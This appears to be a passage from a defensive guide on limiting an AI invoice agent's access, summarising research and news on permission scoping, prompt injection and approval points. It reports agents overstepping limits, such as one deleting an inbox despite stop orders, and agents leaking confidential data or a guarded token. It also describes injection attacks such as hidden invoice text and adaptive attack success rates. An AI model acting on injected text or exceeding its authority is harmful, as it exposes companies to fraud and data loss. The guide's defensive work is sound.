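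The credential should never reach the model. OpenAI recommends keeping it outside the model's context with a credential manager or similar service. The model then receives the text of the contract but no key that it could repeat in a message.

The contracts system then makes its own check when the request arrives. OpenAI says a request should establish who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify all this. This second check matters most for payments, because the situation may have changed since the service issued the credential. For example, the clerk may have already paid the invoice by hand, and only the payment system would have a record of it.

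If the agent needs something else, such as an older contract, OpenAI recommends a new grant or stronger approval for sensitive actions, so that the agent's access does not grow unnoticed. A short expiry also limits how long a stolen credential works. However, a credential that has already been issued may keep working for a while after someone orders the agent to stop.

The chain has drawbacks. If each invoice needs about five credentials, the service issues 500 a day, far too many for a person to approve individually, so it has to run automatically. When it fails, invoice processing stops. The service is also an attractive target, since whoever controls it can issue credentials for everything the agent might use.

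### Access by role, by task and on behalf of a user

A company can base the agent's permissions on its role, its current task or the person it is working for.

| Basis | What the invoice agent may reach | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Everything that invoice work ever requires | Access to payroll or engineering files | Every supplier's contract stays open during every invoice |
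| Task | The records for one invoice | Misuse of records that have nothing to do with that invoice | Someone must work out what each task needs, and a mistake stops the work |
| User | Only what the person who started the task may reach | The warehouse trainee learning a rival supplier's prices | More complex tokens, and wide access when a senior person starts the task |

Companies settled on granting access by role because giving a person new permissions for each task would take too much time. Role-based access is easy to maintain, but it gives the agent the same permissions for every invoice, so the agent can read a chemicals supplier's contract while it processes an invoice for cartons.

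An agent acting on behalf of a user works with a token that gives it that user's rights and no others. Goel notes that this approach keeps a clear record of who asked for what, but needs extra infrastructure, can complicate work when the user's rights are narrow, and leaves the agent less able to work by itself. In the invoice trial, a batch that starts automatically at night would have no user whose rights the agent could take on.

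The three approaches work best together. The agent then receives only the permissions that all of them allow:

granted = role ∩ task ∩ user

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain". When the clerk starts the carton task, her rights and the agent's role both cover all the contracts, but the task covers only one, so the agent can read only that one. When the trainee asks about a rival's prices, the agent can read no contracts because his rights cover none. If the finance manager starts a task, the agent does not gain her right to release large payments, because its role at the drafting stage does not include releasing payments.

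### The invoice agent's permissions

The following table shows one way the manufacturer could write the agent's permissions. All the limits in it are invented. "This supplier" means the supplier that the company's software identified before the agent started.

| Resource | Access | Limit | Expiry | What the system refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Read | One email and its attachments | 15 minutes | Other messages, sending, deleting, new forwarding rules |
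| Purchase orders | Read | This supplier's open orders | 15 minutes | Creating, changing or approving an order |
| Contracts folder | Read | This supplier's current contract | 15 minutes | Other contracts, searches across the folder, any change |
| Supplier records | Read | This supplier's entry, including bank details | 15 minutes | New suppliers, changed bank details |
| Payment drafts | Write | One draft per invoice, with a note to the clerk | 15 minutes | Release, a second draft for the same invoice, messages to anyone else |
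| Payment release, last stage only | Write | One payment of up to €500 to the account on record; €2,000 a day in total | 5 minutes, single use | Larger sums, part-payments, other accounts, invoices without a purchase order |
| Model provider | Send text | The company's own account, with a spending cap | One working day | Other accounts and services |
| Everything else, including payroll and logs | None | None | None | Every request |

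Several of these limits address failures described earlier. The fraudster's white-on-white line cannot redirect a payment in the last stage because the agent cannot change bank details. A reminder for an invoice the agent has already handled does not trigger a second payment, provided the system recognises the invoice number. A subscription renewal without a purchase order goes to the clerk, however useful the agent rates it.

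The limits in the table also make the agent less useful. If the contract is missing, the agent cannot search old correspondence for the agreed price, so it has to hand the invoice to the clerk. After four payments of €460, the daily limit blocks a fifth. The manufacturer should record how often each limit stops legitimate work during the trial, so that it can change a particular limit for a known reason instead of relaxing them all.

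### Can software work out what each task needs?

The manufacturer can write its table by hand because the agent does one kind of work. A general office assistant might summarise a report in one task and query a database in the next, and nobody has time to write permissions for each request. A company could instead have software read each request and predict which permissions it needs. Two 2026 papers by Halil Burak Noyan, an independent researcher, examine this idea.

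#### The invented company

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built the test data around TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 requests that TechCorp staff might make. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Most requests needed only two to four.

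An expert labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's choices, and the expert's labels differed from the model's on at least one permission in 20 of them. The expert then reviewed the disagreements and found that half were their own errors. This raised agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), from 0.917 to 0.967. The lower figure is the fairer measure of independent agreement, because the higher one was calculated after the expert had seen the model's reasoning.

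Writing the requests also revealed mistakes in TechCorp's role permissions. In the first version, 46 plausible requests needed permissions the department's role lacked. Finance, for example, had no access to the issue tracker. Noyan widened some roles and rewrote the policy where a department should have used another route, after which three conflicts remained. A company could do the same before its trial by checking a few dozen real tasks against the permissions it plans to grant.

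#### How often the predictions were wrong

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained RoBERTa-large on 500 of the requests and kept the other 100 for testing. RoBERTa-large is a fairly small language model that a company can run on its own machines. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that received instructions and six examples. Both models gave a confidence value for each permission, and riskier permissions required higher confidence.

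| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with needed access withheld | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks with excess access granted | 23% | 42% |
| Precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The small model more often withheld access the agent needed than granted too much. That is the safer mistake, because it interrupts the work but gives an attacker nothing extra to use. At the model's error rate, about one request in five would fail or need a person's help. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

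Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: needed access withheld in under 10% of tasks, and precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. The closest attempt used a fixed list to decide on external email and left the other permissions to the small model. It reached a precision of 0.940 but withheld needed access in 18% of tasks.

Predicting permissions still removed much more excess access than roles did. Noyan gave the riskiest permissions three points, medium ones two and the mildest one, and measured the share of points each method removed compared with granting every task all 15 permissions. Roles alone removed 27.9%, and roles with predictions removed 84.4%. The comparison is generous because few companies would grant everything. It also counts withholding a permission the task needs as a gain, so a system that granted nothing would score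 100%. Measured against the access that roles still allowed, the predictions removed 78.3%.

#### What the invented tasks leave out

All the requests were legitimate, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker influences the wording. Noyan expects the predictor to grant too much if it receives a poisoned description. The predictor also receives only the opening request, but when an agent is investigating a fault, its need for the program code may become clear only after it has read the report. Real messages contain more noise and unstated context than synthetic ones. Because the same six departments supplied the training and test requests, the model may have learned their habits, which would not help at another company.

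Noyan's observe-only mode is the most immediately useful part of this work for a trial. The agent keeps its role's permissions, and the software only records each use it would have refused. The company can then see how much work the stricter rules would interrupt before enforcing any of them. The agent still has the wider access meanwhile, so observe-only mode suits invented or low-risk data better than the real contracts.

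### Permissions that become dangerous together

Reviewers who check an agent's permissions one at a time can approve each one and still miss the harm they allow in combination. Reading invoices or contracts is harmless and sending an email is routine, but an agent that can do all three can follow an instruction in a fraudster's invoice to look up a rival's prices in a contract and email them to the fraudster.

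#### Within one agent

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The invoice agent has to read invoices from outside the company, and it needs the contracts for some of them. This is why it has no email access in the table above.

A bank transfer usually carries a short text for the recipient. In the last stage, an agent that can write this text could use it to leak a price to whoever receives the payment. The payment system should fill in the text itself, using only the invoice number.

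TechCorp's rules show how hard it is to ban combinations of permissions outright. One rule barred any agent that could read the database from sending external email, but Noyan exempted finance because its work includes writing to auditors and vendors. An invoice agent could therefore have kept both permissions.

Another rule blocked web access for any agent that could read uploaded files. When Noyan tested the rules on the role permissions alone, without the predictor, this rule blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. None of the 28 needed to read an uploaded file, but every role included that permission. A rule that applied only when an agent tried to use both permissions in the same task should avoid most of these blocks, though Noyan did not test one.

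After a permission is revoked, an agent's context still contains what it has read, so Parkinson and colleagues propose tracking what the agent has been able to reach during a session, which lasts until someone discards that context. The three properties they track are untrusted input (U), sensitive data (S), and a channel that communicates externally or changes something (X). The system refuses any request that would bring all three into one session, even if the agent no longer has the earlier access.

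Below that limit, access becomes more expensive as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The agent has a budget, and the price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden set that the session already contains. With one of the three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. Adding the third would make the price infinite. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. An agent that has seen untrusted text pays 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code in a public repository. Reading and writing there costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units, because writing to a public repository adds X. Access also expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

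In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, a hidden instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but the system refuses to let it publish, both while it has that access and after it loses it. The example is a simulation with illustrative numbers, and Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether real agents would respond to the prices. The refusals depend on someone labelling every tool correctly and on the agent having no other credentials.

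The rule would forbid the last stage of the invoice trial as planned, because the agent reads outside text and confidential contracts in the same session and then makes payments. The manufacturer could instead have the agent fill in a form with only the supplier number, invoice number and amount, and have an ordinary program check these against the records and pay. The manufacturer should also start each invoice with an empty context, so that the agent no longer has one supplier's prices when it opens the next supplier's email.

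#### Across several agents

Splitting work between agents can hide a dangerous combination of access instead of removing it. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent that approves payments after reading the invoice agent's notes. The invoice agent cannot approve anything, and the approving agent never sees an email from outside. But if a fraudster's text ends up in the notes, the approving agent will read it. The invoice agent can then influence a decision it has no permission to make.

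Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such links. Two agents are connected if one can write somewhere the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. To decide which connections matter, Parisel arranges the company's resources as a tree and measures the distance between two actions:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, where the whole company is at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between a market report in finance and a deployment policy in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. When two agents have a connection, the method takes the largest distance between what one can write and what the other can read. If the agents exchange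 messages, it takes the largest distance between any of their actions instead. It flags the pair if that distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

The method then checks the flagged agents for three patterns: an agent influences another agent whose access it can also approve, an agent influences the one that approves its access, or a chain of agents connects two areas that the company wants to keep apart. The method is only theoretical so far, with one invented example and no trial in a real company.

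The method can also miss the danger in the invoice trial. If both agents work only within finance, at depth 2, the distance between them cannot exceed 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.22, which would leave this pair out even though one agent influences the other's payments. The manufacturer would need a much lower threshold and would then have more harmless pairs to review.

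An agent can also have effects beyond its own access, through ordinary software or through people. Goel describes a sandboxed coding agent that can start an automated build. The build runs outside the sandbox with production credentials, so an agent that can change the build script can use those credentials indirectly. At Meta, according to Poghosyan's column, an internal agent answered an engineer's question with wrong advice that no person had reviewed. Another employee used their own access to follow the advice, which exposed company and user data for two hours.

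In a small trial, the administrator can look for such links without the mathematics. For every place the invoice agent can write, the administrator lists the people and programs that read it and what each can do next. In the drafting stage, the list should contain the clerk and the payment system. If it also contains a program that pays approved drafts overnight, that program should check the clerk's approval in the payment system, where the agent cannot write, and ignore any mention of approval in the agent's note.

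## Limiting what outside text can make the agent do

Narrow permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do, but anyone who can email the shared mailbox can still try to mislead the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of language models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A company therefore has to assume that some planted text will work, and arrange the agent's task so that such text can achieve little.

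### How an email becomes an instruction

For the carton invoice, the model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email and PDF as a single stream of text. The harness usually marks where each part begins, but the markers are also text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the company's instructions than any in the supplier's text, but no mechanism guarantees that it will.

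Planted instructions can also come from a web page, a tool's output or a message from another agent. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as its user's instructions do.

A company can tell the agent to ignore instructions in emails, but OpenAI considers this a weak defence on its own. In its example, a code repository contains text directing a coding agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a repair but cannot merge it into the product. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach production.

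TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by the firm AE Studio that shows how unevenly models obey a written rule. Coding agents had to repair a program while guarding a secret token, and a forum of other agents offered the solution in exchange for the token. The agents gave it up in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol refused every such request in its 50 trials, while cheaper models accounted for much of the leaking.

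### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Parkinson and colleagues took the three properties in their pricing scheme from this rule.

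The rule works by removing a step that an attack needs. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an assistant to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant reads the spam (A), can access the inbox (B), and can send a message out (C). The developer can let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, give it no real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

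The best property to remove depends on the agent's task. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has to search the web and know its user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books anything. It also may not visit web addresses it composed itself, because an address can carry private data to the site's owner. An internal coding agent needs to access and change production systems, so Meta restricts what it reads. A filter checks who wrote each piece of material, and people review material the filter wrongly excluded.

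An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. This loss must be permanent because the web text remains in the agent's context.

Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", meaning that the reduction does not depend on how the model behaves. That holds only if someone has classified the inputs and tools correctly. A criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox can send hostile text from an address the company has classified as safe. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its answers.

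### Redesigning the invoice agent

The last stage of the trial, as planned, breaks this rule because the invoice agent has all three properties. In the drafting stage, the agent cannot complete a payment, so that stage complies as long as the clerk really checks each draft.

Removing any single property from the last stage does not work well. An agent that reads no outside text cannot process invoices, and a list of approved senders fails when someone hijacks a supplier's mailbox. If the agent loses access to the contracts, it can still access the payment system, which is also sensitive. Taking away its power to pay returns the trial to the drafting stage.

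The manufacturer can instead separate the part that reads from the part that acts. The form and payment program suggested earlier would then fit into a sequence like this one:

1. A model reads the email and PDF in a session with no tools and no contracts. It fills in a form with the order number, invoice number, quantity, unit price and total.
2. An ordinary program rejects any value in the wrong format. It also checks that the order belongs to the supplier whom the company's software identified beforehand.
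3. If the unit price differs from the order, the program starts a separate model session with only that supplier's contract. The program writes the question itself, using the item and delivery date from the order. The model may return only a price and a clause number.
4. A payment program, which contains no model, multiplies 400 cartons by €1.15 and compares the result with the €460 on the form. If they agree and the sum is no more than €500, it pays the account on record.

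The fraudster's hidden white text can now change only the values on the form. The form has no field for bank details, and the model that reads the PDF has no access to contracts, so it can't disclose them. If the hidden text raises the total to €490, it no longer matches the result of the multiplication, and the invoice goes to the clerk.

If the form had a free-text field for remarks, the fraudster's sentence could reach the next model through it. Even an invoice number can contain a few words, so the program should accept only invoice numbers with the length and characters that the supplier normally uses.

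A fraudster who knows about an open order could still have the genuine supplier paid for goods that never arrived, unless the program also checks the delivery record. The supplier may have written parts of the contract, so its text is not entirely safe either. If a price is more than, say, 10% above the order, the program could send it to the clerk.

The design also loses much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. If a supplier writes that the buyer agreed to a new price by telephone, the form has no field for this, so the clerk has to handle it. The system is now largely ordinary software that calls a model twice. That is a reasonable trade-off for payments made without a clerk, and the manufacturer can keep the freer agent for drafting.

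### Which defences use ordinary code and which rely on a model

Separating reading from acting is one of several defences. These defences differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

| Defence | What ordinary code decides | What a model decides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Whether to withhold text that the filter has flagged | Usually, whether the text is an attack | An attack worded like normal business |
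| Separate reader | What the reader can access and which formats the form accepts | The values on the form | A false but plausible value |
| Tracking where data came from | Whether data with a certain label may reach a certain tool | Nothing, if people or fixed rules assign the labels | Hostile text from a source with the wrong label |
| Outbound check | Exact matches, permitted recipients and fixed formats | Whether reworded text is confidential | A paraphrase |

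#### Filtering what comes in

An input filter examines text before the agent's model receives it. Meta's Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are examples. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it. The model still receives that text and decides what to do with it.

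Goel rates input checks as cheap and broadly useful but imperfect, because attackers can evade them and hostile text often resembles legitimate text. In the invoice mailbox, for example, a supplier who has changed banks and a fraudster may both ask the manufacturer to use a new account, so blocking all such messages would also block honest ones. Filters are still worth having, since agents without them can readily follow hostile instructions. In Goel's small test on GPT-5.1, an agent with no filter followed instructions planted in repository files in 9 of 10 runs.

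#### Tracking where data came from

In information-flow control, software labels data and carries those labels over to anything made from it. The result gets the lowest trust level and the highest confidentiality level among its inputs. If a model has both an untrusted email and a confidential contract in its context, the software has to label everything the model writes as untrusted and confidential, because it cannot tell which source influenced which word. A fixed rule can then prevent that text from triggering a payment or leaving the company. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach, which PYMNTS describes as deterministic, unlike a probabilistic filter.

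The drawback is that labels spread quickly. Once the agent reads one email, all its later output in that session is labeled untrusted, and a strict rule would stop most of its work. Separating the reader helps with this too, because a program can check a number on the form against the order before another program relies on it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a simpler version that labels the whole session instead of each piece of data. They describe their method as an approximation. It loses track of data that the agent passes to an unrelated user or program, and it assumes that the company discards the session's context, memory and caches at the end.

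#### Checking what goes out

An outbound check inspects a message or file before it leaves. Code can reliably find a known account number or the exact title of a contract. It is less reliable with a price, which an agent can write in words, convert into another currency or describe as "about 5% more than last year". A model may recognise such paraphrases, but it can also miss them or block harmless text.

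Goel considers output filtering a treatment for symptoms. It can remove a password from an answer, but it does not prevent exposure through a changed setting or a file that another program produces. The invoice trial is safer if the agent cannot send out any free text. If the manufacturer later wants automatic replies to suppliers, a program can fill in a fixed template from the order record.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

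Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, uses a program rather than a model to check whether each attack succeeded. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers may also count a case as a success if any of several attempts works.

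Older scores are often a poor guide to how well a defence will resist a determined attacker. In autumn 2025, researchers used language models to keep rewriting their attacks and raised the success rate against twelve popular defences from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). A score is therefore useful only if readers also know how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker could revise them.

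#### Current models

The table below combines two recent tests. The first column of figures gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. These figures come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other two columns come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with a fixed text, which the attacker could then revise, for up to 64 attempts in total.

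| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | *BrowseSafe++*, original text | *BrowseSafe++*, up to 64 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0.6% | 78.8% |
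| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2.9% | 92.9% |

GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 against the original texts but much worse once the attacker could revise them. A company that tested only with the original texts would have chosen the model that did worse against revised ones. The Gray Swan figures can't be compared directly with the others because the tasks differ, and Anthropic has an interest in its own models' scores.

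The attacker's goal also affected the success rate in *BrowseSafe++*. Attacks meant to make Sonnet 5 change something in an application succeeded in 7.9% of tasks, while attacks meant to corrupt its answer succeeded in 40.6%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 28.5% and 81.4%. The redesigned invoice process relies on a model's answer, the completed form, so the checks on the form are essential.

#### Repeated attempts

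More attempts help an attacker, but not as much as a simple calculation suggests. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Single prompt injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%, so attacks evidently succeed quickly in some cases but fail many times in others.

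The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The Decoder reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result is encouraging for customers of that software, but it is much weaker evidence about the same model in a harness a company built itself.

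A fraudster can easily send 64 emails to the invoice mailbox, but needs some sign of what went wrong to revise an attack. A mailbox that never replies gives few such signs, so the manufacturer should avoid automatic replies that explain why the agent rejected an invoice. The fraudster can still practise on the same commercial model elsewhere.

A good score against free attack tools is only weak evidence that the manufacturer's agent can resist prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that most researchers withhold their strongest attackers for fear of misuse, and that the one reproducible public tool, Siren, has a very low success rate. The paper's own attacker, however, a group of agents that share notes as they search, found ways to make frontier models follow injected text.

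#### Systems with added defences

Progent is an open-source defence that checks tool calls outside the agent's model and uses a language model to update its rules. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks on the rule-updating model succeeded in only about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases, even when a simulated user approved every request for wider permissions. The result is promising, but the developers attacked their own system and used GPT-4o, a model several generations old.

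In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), LaunchSafe Research set out to repeat the test on a weaker model. The paper notes that an attack succeeds only if the agent can carry out the attacker's goal. A weak agent may therefore seem secure because it is incompetent, and may become easier to exploit when the company upgrades its model.

The results also depend on how successful attacks are counted. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many models, reports that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent when a model judged the outcomes, and 15.4% when fixed checks were used. The attacks also made the agents worse at their legitimate tasks, so a sudden rise in unfinished work during an invoice trial could signal an attack even if no money is missing.

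### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can disclose confidential information while doing a legitimate task for an honest user. Input filters do not prevent this, because the task contains no hostile text. The AI Safety Institutes of Korea and Singapore jointly tested this risk because earlier research had focused on attackers (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

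Some AI agents have exposed screenshots of unreleased software. Developers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change, but agents that worked through GitHub's command line could not do this in private repositories, so some put the screenshots in public repositories and linked to them. The security firm Glow found more than 13,000 exposed screenshots from over 300 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. In 93% of cases, the screenshots were in repositories under a developer's own username, where an employer that monitored only its company account would have missed them.

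Negotiations with suppliers carry a similar risk. In a study that LeadDev describes, an agent negotiating a software renewal gave the vendor suitable details, such as current usage, but also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase its need for licences. An employee would normally know to withhold this information.

An agent that completes its tasks well can still leak information. UKP Lab, a research group in Darmstadt, compared agents that were good at completing their tasks and found leakage rates from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time.

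#### Cyberhaven's test

In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven reported that agents had disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes the test but does not name the five models. The agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance, and could read the relevant internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data.

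The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed confidential information in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those they made entire confidential files public. The other two models did so in 30 of 40 runs. Agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

The safeguards in the test were weak. The documents carried confidentiality markings, and the agent could ask a simulated user for permission, but that user always told it to use its own judgement. Many real managers would be stricter, but their answers could not have prevented the 54 disclosures that happened before the user's first reply. In 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user.

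Cyberhaven classified the results automatically, and people reviewed 29 of the runs. They confirmed a disclosure in all 29 and agreed with the automatic classification in 26. It is therefore fairly credible that the leaks occurred, but we cannot tell how often agents leak elsewhere from one invented company and one publishing task. The task also combined confidential files with a public outlet, which made a leak easy.

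Cyberhaven has a direct commercial interest in the result. On 5 November, Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* (2026) announced a product marketed as stopping sensitive data before it leaves a company. Cyberhaven did not include this product in the experiment, which therefore provides no evidence that it works.

A company can use the result without buying anything by deciding separately what an agent may read and what it may publish. If the manufacturer wanted the invoice agent to publish a report on how quickly it pays its suppliers, the agent would need only invoice and payment dates. A program could copy those dates into a new folder and start the agent in a fresh session with access only to that folder. The report might still be poor, but it could not disclose contract prices because the agent would have no access to them.

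## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Isolation and narrow permissions prevent many harmful actions, but an agent that handles payments must be able to start them, and any payment can be a costly mistake. For such actions, a company can set up an approval point, where the agent cannot continue until an authorised person agrees. Each approval takes someone's time, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them, so the company has to choose these points carefully.

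### Sorting the agent's actions

A consequential action is one that costs a lot, is hard to reverse or affects people outside the company. Examples include payments, deletions and external messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend human review where mistakes would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

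The manufacturer can list everything the agent's tools allow and ask these questions about each action:

- **Impact:** What is the worst result if the action is wrong, or if the agent repeats it all day?
- **Reversibility:** Can the company undo the action without anyone else's help?
- **Outside effect:** Does anyone outside the company receive money, information or a promise?

An action is consequential if even one of the answers is bad. If the manufacturer averaged the answers into a score, a cheap but irreversible deletion could look harmless. The likelihood of a mistake deserves less weight at the start of a trial, because nobody yet knows how often the agent makes them.

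The table applies the questions to the last stage of the invoice trial. The agent keeps the narrow permissions described earlier, so a separate program carries out the actions a person approves.

| Action | Worst result | Can the company undo it? | Outside effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | A wrong draft | Yes, by deleting it | None | No approval |
| Read the supplier's contract | The agent later leaks a price | No | Only if the text leaves | No approval, but access to one contract only |
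| Pay up to €500 to the account on record | €500 per payment, up to the daily cap | Only if the supplier returns the money | Yes | No approval if ordinary code finds that order and price match |
| Pay more than €500 | The full amount | Only if the supplier returns the money | Yes | Approval |
| Pay a new payee | The full amount, possibly to a fraudster | Rarely | Yes | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes astray | The entry, but not the payments | Yes | Approval, after a call to a known number |
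| Email a supplier | A rival's prices leak | No | Yes | Not available in the trial |
| Delete an invoice or log entry | The evidence is gone | Only from a backup | Possibly | Not available in the trial |

Reading a contract is irreversible, but requiring approval for it would help little, because a clerk who sees the request "open contract 318" cannot tell whether the agent will later leak the price.

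### Why the company decides when the agent must ask

The cyber agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its authority will also misjudge when to ask. In OpenAI's example of the signing subscription, the agent treated the renewal as part of its job, so it had no reason to consult anyone. A fraudster could also write in an invoice that the finance manager has already approved the payment.

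The manufacturer should therefore put the rule in the payment program, which can check the amount, the payee and the date of the last change to the bank details. The agent must ask for help at least as often as the rule requires, and may ask more often.

#### Summer Yue's inbox

People can easily mistake an instruction to ask first for an approval point. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had OpenClaw look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware. This is the inbox case from Wang and colleagues' collection mentioned earlier.

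On 23 February, Meta's AI safety director posted that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her emails and continued despite the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer hosting it (PC Gamer, *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*). She called it a "rookie mistake" and explained that the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a "toy inbox".

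According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, the real inbox was so large that the agent condensed its context and lost the instruction. The agent later acknowledged breaking her rule and saved a new one to its memory: to present a plan and get her consent before any bulk action.

Like the old rule, the new one is text that works only if the model receives and follows it. If a program had held each deletion until Yue confirmed it, the emails would have been protected even after the agent lost its instruction.

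The public account comes mainly from Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledges that none of it may have been real. The mechanism is still plausible, because harnesses commonly condense long contexts.

### One approval from proposal to payment

Suppose the packaging supplier sends an invoice for 1,600 cartons at €1.15 each, or €1,840 in total. This is above the €500 limit, so the payment needs approval.

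1. The agent proposes a payment by submitting the supplier number, invoice number and amount.
2. The payment program sees that the amount exceeds €500 and holds the payment. The agent's credential cannot release it.
3. The program looks up the account number, the order, the delivery record and the contract price in the company's own systems. It shows them to the clerk along with the original PDF.
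4. The clerk signs in with her own account on a device the agent cannot reach, confirms her identity with a code from her phone, and approves or refuses the payment.
5. The program records who decided, when, and what the screen showed. It then makes exactly this payment, once. If nobody answers by the end of the day, the request expires and no money moves.

#### When the action changes after approval

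If the agent can still edit the draft after step 4, the clerk's approval gives very little protection. She may approve €1,840 for the packaging supplier, and the program may then pay a different sum to someone else. The log would still show a valid approval for that payment.

The program can prevent this with a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the payment. In practice, any change to those details produces a different hash. The program calculates one when the clerk approves and another just before it pays, and it goes ahead only if

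H(payee, account, amount, invoice) at payment = H(payee, account, amount, invoice) at approval.

The hashed details have to include the account number itself. If the hash covered only the supplier number, someone could change the supplier's bank details between approval and payment, and the two hashes would still match.

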